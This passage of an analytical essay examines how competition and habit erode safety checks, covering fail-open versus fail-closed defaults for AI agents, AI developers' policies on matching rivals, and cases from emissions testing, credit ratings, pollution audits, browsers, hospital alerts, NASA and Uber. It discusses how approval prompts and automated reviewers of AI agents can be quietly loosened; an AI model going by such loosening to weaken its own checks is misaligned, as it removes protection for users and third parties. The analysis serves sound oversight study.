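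Even that push may be missing if disasters are rare. An expected harm of 8 per customer could mean a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 8,000. With 70 customers, the permissive firm would have about a 7% chance of any incident in a year. In most years, buyers would see an agent that finished more work and did no damage, and they would reasonably conclude that the cautious firm was fussy. At the same rate, a company with millions of users would have thousands of incidents a year. Its buyers could learn from these, provided the victims know which agent was responsible and say so in public.

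Reputation can also reward the wrong firm. Choi and colleagues note that the early firm's larger market share can be read as a premium for safety, since its product has survived public use while the latecomer's has usually only passed a test. A firm that gambled recklessly and got lucky would earn the same premium as a careful one.

A rival can also respond in later years. At s = 0.25, if both firms are fail-closed and one switches to fail-open, it gains 60 in the first year. If its rival then follows, both stay fail-open and each loses 100 a year compared with before. A firm that expects to be in business for long should therefore stay fail-closed. At s = 0.05, though, it would gain 172 at once and lose only 20 a year, so switching would leave it ahead for more than eight years. The threat of retaliation also depends on the rival noticing the change. Anyone can see that a product has removed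 its approval prompts, but a small change to the threshold of an automated reviewer is nearly invisible from outside.

Some buyers seem to care about caution, since Anthropic left auto mode optional for its enterprise customers. Large companies have the most to lose from their own agents and can pay people to check them, so a reputation for caution should be worth most with these customers. It should be worth least when the damage is rare and harms third parties.

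### Developers' rules about their rivals

Two leading AI developers have safety rules that take their competitors' behaviour into account. These rules cover the training and release of whole models, and they show how competing firms themselves describe the problem.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the safeguards the company requires for models capable of contributing to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and publish information to show that they are.

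The framework's reasoning is that a rival's release raises the baseline risk and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. That makes sense for deliberate misuse, since a criminal whom one model refuses can go to another. It is much less convincing for accidents. If OpenAI's agent deletes a hospital's records, the damage is the same whether or not a rival has released a more careless agent.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. One weakness is that it judges each change by the risk that change adds. Several firms could each loosen their safeguards a little in response to a careless competitor, correctly finding that their own change added little risk, and together add a good deal. The duty to stay more protective than the competitor limits how far they can go, but that limit depends on how careful the least careful developer is.

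As Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked the safeguards that a model's capabilities called for. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quoted an executive who had told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, the version in effect from July) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

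An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. "Highly capable" roughly means able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or to accelerate AI progress dramatically. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same argument, it promises to match their safety and to delay if necessary. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to equal it but will not necessarily delay anything.

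None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to loosen safeguards is greatest. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

The promise to match careful competitors is meant for the middle range of the customer game, where each firm stays cautious if it can trust the others to do the same. That trust requires strong evidence about every competitor. If Anthropic had five competitors, each independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all five were careful would be only 59%.

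The two companies also differ in what they do when they can't tell how a rival is behaving. OpenAI keeps its requirements strict until it has confirmed that another developer is lax, whereas Anthropic has to match its competitors only once it has strong evidence that they are careful. On this point, OpenAI's rule is fail-closed and Anthropic's is closer to fail-open, although Anthropic keeps some protections in place either way. Since developers usually know little about each other's unreleased models, these defaults may matter more than the detailed conditions.

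In August 2026, OpenAI unilaterally slowed its model development. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Under that framework, OpenAI must halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to TechSpot, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in the same period, Anthropic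 said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

This is evidence against the idea that competition makes unilateral caution impossible. It is also a favourable case, because the trouble was already public and a breach threatens the developer's own systems as well as other people's, so the developer would bear an unusually large share of the harm. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by then, but the post still linked to the April 2025 version.

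In late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for rival developers in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post, says the company described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. Bueno de Mesquita says such proposals make commercial sense because common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. OpenAI has not yet specified the first threshold or what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

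## Have safety checks in other industries loosened under competition?

Vehicle emissions testing is a real market that closely resembles the two-firm customer game. Many governments license private garages to test exhausts and let drivers choose the garage. A driver whose car fails faces a repair bill, while most of the people who breathe the exhaust are not the garage's customers. A garage that correctly fails dirty cars can therefore lose business to a more lenient one nearby.

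### Garages that test their own customers' cars

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. Failing a car was expensive for the station, because the car's owner was 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

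Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from an average of 93%, which means that about 1 in 100 of the cars that should have failed passed instead.

The main doubt is that stations in crowded areas may differ from isolated ones in ways the data don't capture, but three findings make this less likely. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The effect was about a quarter of a point for cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to fake, and roughly zero for newer cars. Stations in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established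 stations did.

A much larger effect appeared in Chile, where many towns have only one testing firm and the transport ministry decides when to admit another. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) used over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to follow the same cars and firms before and after a competitor arrived, which happened in 13 markets. A competitor's entry raised a car's chance of passing at an existing firm by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the smog test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firms were rejecting only about half as many polluting cars. Pass rates had started to climb at least two quarters before the competitor opened, which suggests that firms were already building a reputation for easy passes.

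Most of the loosening came with the first rival, and later ones added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the tiny effects in the United States, where nearly every station already has competitors. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found virtually no effect, even though test readings in Chile cluster suspiciously just below the legal limits. They also cite older research from California that found state officials rejected cars more than twice as often as private stations did. A small effect from one more competitor is therefore poor evidence that competition is harmless, because most of the loosening may already have happened.

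Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% at monitors in the Chilean markets that gained a competitor, but traffic accidents did not increase. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers notice bad brakes even after a lenient inspection and either repair them or drive more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to repair a dirty exhaust that has passed. The pollution figure is less certain than the pass rates, because the ministry added competitors mainly where the number of vehicles was growing, and the extra traffic could explain some of the increase.

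Their model of two stations has the same three ranges as the customer game. If a station that cheats alone attracts two-thirds of the drivers, their formulas imply that both stations cheat when the expected penalty per test is less than a quarter of the fee, and are honest when it is more than a third. Between those limits, each does what it expects the other to do. Two honest stations always earn more than two cheating ones, because they split the same drivers without risking their licences. Chilean firms nevertheless began cheating as soon as they had a rival.

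Barahona and colleagues say stricter enforcement has limits because officials already visit each Chilean station about once a week but can't easily see whether someone has manipulated a test. They propose instead that firms bid to be the only tester in an area, as firms do in some European countries. They estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be with a single operator.

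### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating and wants a high one, while investors use it for free and want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, but a smaller agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

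Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's uneven growth across industries to measure the effect of competition. Between 1995 and 2006, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. Adjusting further for each firm's finances and usual rating reduced the figure to about one in nine.

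The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's market share was low, firms that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that a rating agency protects its reputation because it expects to earn a lot from it later, and competition reduces those earnings. Feedback is also slow, since many bonds get their first rating ten or even twenty years before they fall due.

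The evidence here is weaker than in Chile because Fitch didn't enter industries at random. It may have grown fastest where defaults were hard to predict anyway. Becker and Milbourn checked whether ordinary accounting figures also predicted defaults less well in those industries, and found that the figures did not. But when Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they found no relation after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

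Later studies of other markets mostly support Becker and Milbourn's findings. HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) describes an international study in which global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's ratings of governments were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did.

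*Economic Consequences of Bias in Fair Value Accounting* (Aobdia, Kim and Stice, 2024) examines Korean agencies that estimate bond prices for financial institutions. After a new agency entered, the estimates became more biased upward, especially for bonds that did not trade and so had no market price to check the estimates against.

### Changing who picks the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480), while the work at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened even though auditors needed recertification every two years and could lose their licence for a false report.

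*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution board, that tested another system. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half of them kept the old arrangement. For each of the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.

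Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

To see how bad the old system was, Duflo and colleagues also sent the colleges to some of the plants that had kept it, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, and most of their readings were just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of their readings.

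The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply a result of attracting more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the other plants, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the pollution board.

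The main limitation is that the researchers made all these changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. Re-checks would have less effect on an auditor who still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the work.

The regulator also has to act on honest reports. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. Some auditors still cheated under the new system, where 39% of particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges measured.

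The Gujarat experiment took away plants' power to choose their auditors without reducing the number of audit firms. This may be a more practical remedy than the Chilean proposal for local monopolies. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the match. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

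### Browsers that load the page anyway

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to a secret key. If a thief steals a bank's key, the bank asks the issuer to revoke the certificate, and the issuer adds it to a list of revoked certificates. But the certificate still looks valid until it expires, which may take months, so the browser has to ask the issuer's server whether it has been revoked.

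When a browser checks whether a certificate has been revoked, it sometimes gets no answer. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls it a "hard fail" if the browser then treats the certificate as invalid and a "soft fail" if it treats it as valid. A hard fail is a fail-closed default, and a soft fail is a fail-open one. For years, browsers mostly chose the soft fail.

If only one browser refused to open pages when a certificate check got no answer, it would annoy its users. The issuer's server may be down, or a Wi-Fi hotspot may block every outside server until the user signs in, on a page whose certificate also needs checking. If 1 visit in 1,000 got no answer, someone who makes 100 visits a day would be refused a page about every ten days, almost always for no good reason. The same page would open in another browser, which is free to install, so the user would probably blame the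 strict one. If all browsers refused such pages, issuers would have to make their servers more reliable, but one browser with a modest share of users can't force them to.

If the browser loads the page without an answer from the issuer, the check fails when the user needs it. To use the bank's stolen key, the thief usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, perhaps by running the hotspot. The thief can then also block the browser's request to the issuer, so the browser gets no answer and loads the thief's copy of the bank's site.

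In 2012, Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, wrote on his blog, ImperialViolet, that certificate revocation checks that let a connection proceed when they get no answer are like a "seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks also took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and they compromised users' privacy.

Google therefore had little to lose by dropping most of these online checks from Chrome, a change that The Register (2012) reported. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* explains that Chrome relied instead on a list of only the most important revocations, which Google compiled and sent to each browser. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to replace their certificates, and some users considered switching the online checks back on. Langley advised in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that this would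 make them no safer. He was probably right, since a check that an attacker can switch off stops few serious attacks and still slows down every legitimate visit.

Mozilla found a better option in CRLite, which compresses the list of revoked certificates so that every copy of Firefox can store it and check it locally. In an early trial described by Insufficient Coffee (2020), the local check was faster than the online one almost 99% of the time, and when it was slower, the difference was usually small.

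Mozilla brought CRLite to desktop Firefox in 2025 and then began rolling it out to Android phones. Mozilla says the system stores all revocations with about 300 kilobytes of updates a day, whereas other browsers' lists hold only a small fraction of them. Because Firefox checks its own copy of the list instead of contacting the certificate's issuer, an attacker at a hotspot can't block the check, and an issuer's outage no longer interrupts the visit. An attacker who blocked updates for long enough could presumably leave the list out of date. When Firefox refuses a page because of the list, the certificate has almost certainly been revoked, so Mozilla loses few users by being strict.

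In August 2025, Mozilla's *CRLite* described Firefox as the only browser with fast, complete and private checks. Mozilla now promotes this as a reason to use Firefox, but also says it hopes other browsers will copy it.

Mozilla may have finished CRLite, more than five years after the first trials, for a reason other than competition for users. Ristić (2025) points out in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* that Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of certificates, was about to stop answering online revocation checks. Mozilla would soon have been unable to use those checks for a large share of the web.

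### Where competition did less harm

In 1978, the US government began deregulating airline fares and routes, and many people feared that airlines would cut spending on safety. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the research in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and found that the industry's safety record had continued to improve. But aircraft and air traffic control were improving too, so accidents might have fallen even faster without the new competition. Rose's earlier study of 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 found that airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller ones. Competition could therefore still reduce safety by leaving airlines short of money.

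Airlines differ from smog-test stations in several ways. A crash kills the airline's own customers and crew, destroys an expensive aircraft and makes the news the same day. Deregulation also left federal safety rules in place, and an airline could not replace a strict government inspector with a lenient one.

Becker and Milbourn cite two more exceptions from finance. When S&P entered the market for insurance company ratings, which a single agency had dominated, the ratings became more informative. Competition among stock analysts also had good effects. Investors who use their recommendations pay for them indirectly and learn fairly soon whether a short-term forecast was right.

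### What separates the cases

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who suffers if it wrongly says yes | How quickly the mistake shows | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog tests in Chile | The driver | Mostly other people | Almost never traced to one car | Rejections halved after a rival entered |
| Corporate credit ratings | The borrower | Investors | Often after years | Ratings rose, but the cause is disputed |
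| Pollution audits in Gujarat | The plant, until the reform | People living nearby | Only if someone re-measures | Random assignment and re-checks cut false readings by about 80% |
| Online certificate checks | The user, by choosing a browser | The user | Seldom | Browsers mostly loaded the page |
| Airline safety | The government | Passengers, crew and the airline | At once after a crash | The safety record kept improving |

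The clearest difference between safety checks that loosened and those that held is whether the inspected party could choose a more lenient inspector. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly about plants that could not dismiss them, although better pay and re-checks also helped. For the same reason, some proposals would have someone other than the developer assign the evaluators of AI systems.

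Competition can loosen safety checks even when customers bear the risk themselves, though the problem is worse when the harm falls on outsiders. Browser users were at risk from stolen certificates, but strict checks still didn't attract them because they saw every needless refusal and hardly ever saw an attack. In Chile, drivers could feel bad brakes for themselves, which may be why lenient safety inspections did not lead to more accidents.

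Customers choose AI agents much as drivers choose garages, so competition should loosen checks that protect strangers more than checks that protect the user's own files. Several developers already compete for these customers. If agents resemble Chilean garages, most of the loosening may therefore happen before anyone starts to measure it.

The browser case also suggests that a cautious developer could enforce some checks strictly without waiting for its rivals. Mozilla was able to refuse bad certificates once it had a check that was faster, seldom wrong and protected from interference by attackers. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a fixed rule, such as a list of approved recipients, which a developer can enforce strictly without losing many customers.

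## How do overrides become normal and safety margins shrink?

Even a hospital or space agency with no competitors can come to ignore its own safeguards, without anyone there deciding to accept more danger.

Suppose people take 100,000 actions, of which 100 (0.1%) are dangerous. A check that flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the harmless ones would raise 90 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. Someone who gets ten alarms a day would see a real one about every six working days and might not recognise it, since an averted danger often looks the same as a false alarm.

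If each false denial costs $5, heeding every flag is still worthwhile as long as the average dangerous action would do more than about $280 of damage. But the person who gets the flags loses the time and may never suffer the damage. If that person overrides nine flags in ten without reading them, the check stops only 9 of the 100 dangerous actions, even though its measured accuracy has not changed.

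The table shows how the odds change when the check improves.

| The check flags | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of dangerous actions, 5% of harmless ones | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 99% of dangerous actions, 5% of harmless ones | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 90% of dangerous actions, 1% of harmless ones | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 90% of dangerous actions, 0.1% of harmless ones | 90 | 100 | 47% |

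Flagging fewer harmless actions makes a flag much more believable, while catching more dangerous ones barely helps. If 0.1% of actions are dangerous, about 1% of the actions refused by Claude Code's fast filter would be dangerous, compared with about 17% for the full reviewer.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe a drug that may react badly with another one the patient takes, but doctors can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 56.3% and 95.6% of these interaction alerts. Depending on the study, expert reviewers judged between 0% and 95% of the overrides appropriate. The reviewers within each study mostly agreed, so the range probably reflects differences between the hospitals' alerts and between the studies' criteria.

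*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and doctors accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors who overrode the most alerts, and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 34 raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. The sample included only the doctors who overrode most, so others may well have chosen better.

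Some alerts deserve far less attention. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. Doctors had heeded 182 of the 382, including at least 154 that were irrelevant. The share of relevant alerts across all drugs was probably higher, since the researchers picked these 20 expecting their alerts to be among the least useful.

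A high override rate is weak evidence of carelessness. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, and doctors accepted most of those recommendations.

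Overriding can become a habit. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, who reviewed 44 studies, note that researchers often link doctors' poor acceptance of alerts to "alert fatigue". *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that a doctor misses the occasional alert that could prevent harm. If the 96th alert is also a false alarm, a doctor who correctly overrides 95 alerts and then overrides the 96th without reading it has the same record as one who read all 96.

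### Guards on machines

Factory workers do something similar when they tape down a switch or remove a guard. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines for Germany's accident insurers (*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, 2006). The main result, according to the insurers' umbrella body, DGUV, is that someone had defeated protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, either permanently or for certain jobs.

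The insurers repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022 with a short questionnaire, which 839 people answered. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, 10% of them permanently. This estimate is lower than the 2006 one, and 57.3% of respondents thought the practice had declined over the previous decade. The two estimates are hard to compare, however, because the 2006 project centred on metalworking, and the new survey's estimate for wood and metal firms was 39.6%. Both surveys also relied on experts' estimates, and the insurers recruited the later respondents partly through trade fairs and social media.

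Workers mostly defeat guards when the guards get in the way of their work. Survey respondents named fault-finding as the most common occasion (63.3%), followed by setting up the machine and repairing it. Workers often need to watch the machine move during these jobs, and some manufacturers provide no safe mode for doing so. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when they open. Only 15% said the same about devices such as light barriers, which interfere less with the work.

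Just over half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and respondents were about twice as likely to report that it had led to an accident. Tolerance may encourage workers to defeat safeguards, but managers may also be more tolerant of the practice where machines are badly designed. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts injuries from defeated safeguards at about 10,000 a year.

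### Browser warnings before and after a redesign

When a browser cannot confirm a website's identity, it stops and warns the user, who can leave or click through. Most of these warnings have ordinary causes rather than attacks. Felt's talk *Improving SSL warnings* lists causes such as a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software and the login page of a Wi-Fi hotspot.

In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested new versions of Chrome's warning on people using early releases of the browser in 2014. With the old warning, users turned back 30.9% of the time. Simpler wording in the old layout raised this only to 32.1%. The same wording raised it to 58.3% in a new layout, which had a bright blue button for going back and hid the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced".

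When Google released the new warning to everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Users understood the new warning hardly any better than the old one, so the layout seems to have changed their behaviour without improving their judgement. The redesign probably stopped some attacks along with a much larger number of harmless visits, though Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks. They also worried that some frustrated users would switch browsers.

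### Pressure towards the edge

None of these rates explains why an organisation's safety would get steadily worse. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who had studied industrial accidents for decades, offered an explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The firm goes broke beyond one boundary, the staff have more work than they will accept beyond another, and accidents happen beyond the third.

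Instructions never settle every detail, so people try small variations in how they work. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. They would cancel out if nothing favoured one direction, but managers reward savings and workers prefer methods that take less effort. Both pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third, and the distance left before the third is the safety margin.

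The accident boundary is also the hardest to see. A manager finds out about an overspent budget within weeks, and a tired worker knows at once. But a well-designed system has several layers of defence, so removing one usually has no visible effect.

Suppose a dangerous action comes up once a week and three independent checks each stop 90% of such actions. One in 1,000 gets through, or about one every 19 years. If someone drops one check, one in 100 gets through, or about one every two years. That person still has a 59% chance of seeing no accident in the first year, and if they see none, they will probably conclude that the check was unnecessary. If a colleague in another department then drops a second check for the same reason, an accident happens every ten weeks on average.

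Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew had each saved time or money in ways that seemed reasonable to them, but nobody could see how the savings combined. Rasmussen argues that if the final mistake had not triggered the accident, some other ordinary variation in the work would probably have done so later.

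Safety campaigns push the other way, but in his view they work only while the organisation keeps them up. A wider margin may not help much either, because people tend to use up the extra room.

### Faults that became acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept a known fault in the space shuttle. In January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had known for years that the gas sometimes eroded these seals.

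The shuttle had problems on every mission, so one more problem did not stand out. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the evidence misled the engineers. A flight with damaged seals would be followed by one with little or no damage, which convinced them that they had fixed the fault. If the damage was unusually bad, they could blame odd circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the engineers added heat-resistant putty to the joints, and since the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the fault as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

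The space shuttle's safe returns were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe missions in a row would still have been about 38%. Even with a 1 in 9 risk, it would have been about 6%.

NASA also formally reviewed every launch at four levels, with open argument. Vaughan explains that this didn't help because the senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information. Once the engineers had judged the seals safe to fly, each level passed that judgement up to the next, so the four reviews gave much less protection than four independent ones would have.

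After Challenger, NASA hired more safety staff and promised to put safety ahead of the schedule. Budget cuts later removed many of those staff, and a series of successful missions made the cuts look reasonable. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had been coming loose for years, and engineers had come to accept that as normal too.

Rasmussen and Vaughan describe different causes. In Rasmussen's model, people move towards a danger they can't see because they are trying to save money and effort. The engineers Vaughan studied could see the damage and discussed it openly, but they wrongly took each safe flight as evidence that it was acceptable. An organisation can have both problems at once, as NASA did when it had a schedule to keep.

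### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Uber's engineers worried that their automated driving system would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal crash investigation, describes their solution, called action suppression. When the system detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system gave no alert. After that second, the car braked hard if doing so could still prevent a crash. Otherwise,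 it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The system labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object and later a bicycle, and it discarded its record of her movement whenever the label changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the suppression took up the first second. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before impact.

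In early coverage, Fortune (2018) reported that Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior." The final report instead attributes that decision to technical conflicts. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. By that account, Uber gave up prompt braking by its own system for a smoother ride, but disabled Volvo's because of the conflicts. In a Volvo simulation that assumed perfect sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

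About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It said a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The delayed braking, the disabled Volvo system and the removal of the second operator all made safety depend more on the remaining operator, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB named this operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing failures.

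After the crash, Uber phased out the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing improved software at no more than 25 mph. It also moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, so Volvo's braking could stay on. The technical conflict was real, but Uber solved it within nine months once it had a strong enough reason.

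### What would count against drift?

Investigators look for drift after a disaster and usually find it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 engineering projects tolerate a known fault. Investigators who studied only the projects that ended in disaster would find such faults in about 60% of them, even if the faults had nothing to do with the disasters. To show that tolerating a fault is dangerous, researchers also have to study the projects that survived. Vaughan concedes that hindsight similarly draws attention to the changes at NASA that failed and hides any mistakes that other changes prevented.

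Rasmussen's model is also hard to refute, because one can attribute a shrinking margin to strong pressures and a stable margin to a safety campaign that balanced them. The model is testable only if someone predicts what will change and by when.

By that standard, much of the evidence above does little to show drift. The hospital studies found high override rates but did not follow the same doctors over time, so some doctors may have overridden most alerts from their first week. Uber's one-second delay was a deliberate design choice, and the NTSB does not describe a margin that shrank step by step. The Uber case supports Rasmussen's point about layers of defence better than it supports gradual decline.

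Drift is not inevitable. Chrome users heeded the new warning about as often several months after its release as they had at first, although most of them saw no more than one such warning a month and so had little chance to get used to it. Most of the German respondents thought that workers were defeating fewer guards than ten years earlier. NASA always stopped flying to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, even when it was behind schedule. Drift at NASA affected ambiguous faults that the shuttle had already survived.

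The strongest support for the model is that people seem to resist a safeguard less when it burdens them less, as with the light barriers. Even this evidence comes from a survey taken at one time, which can't show a decline.

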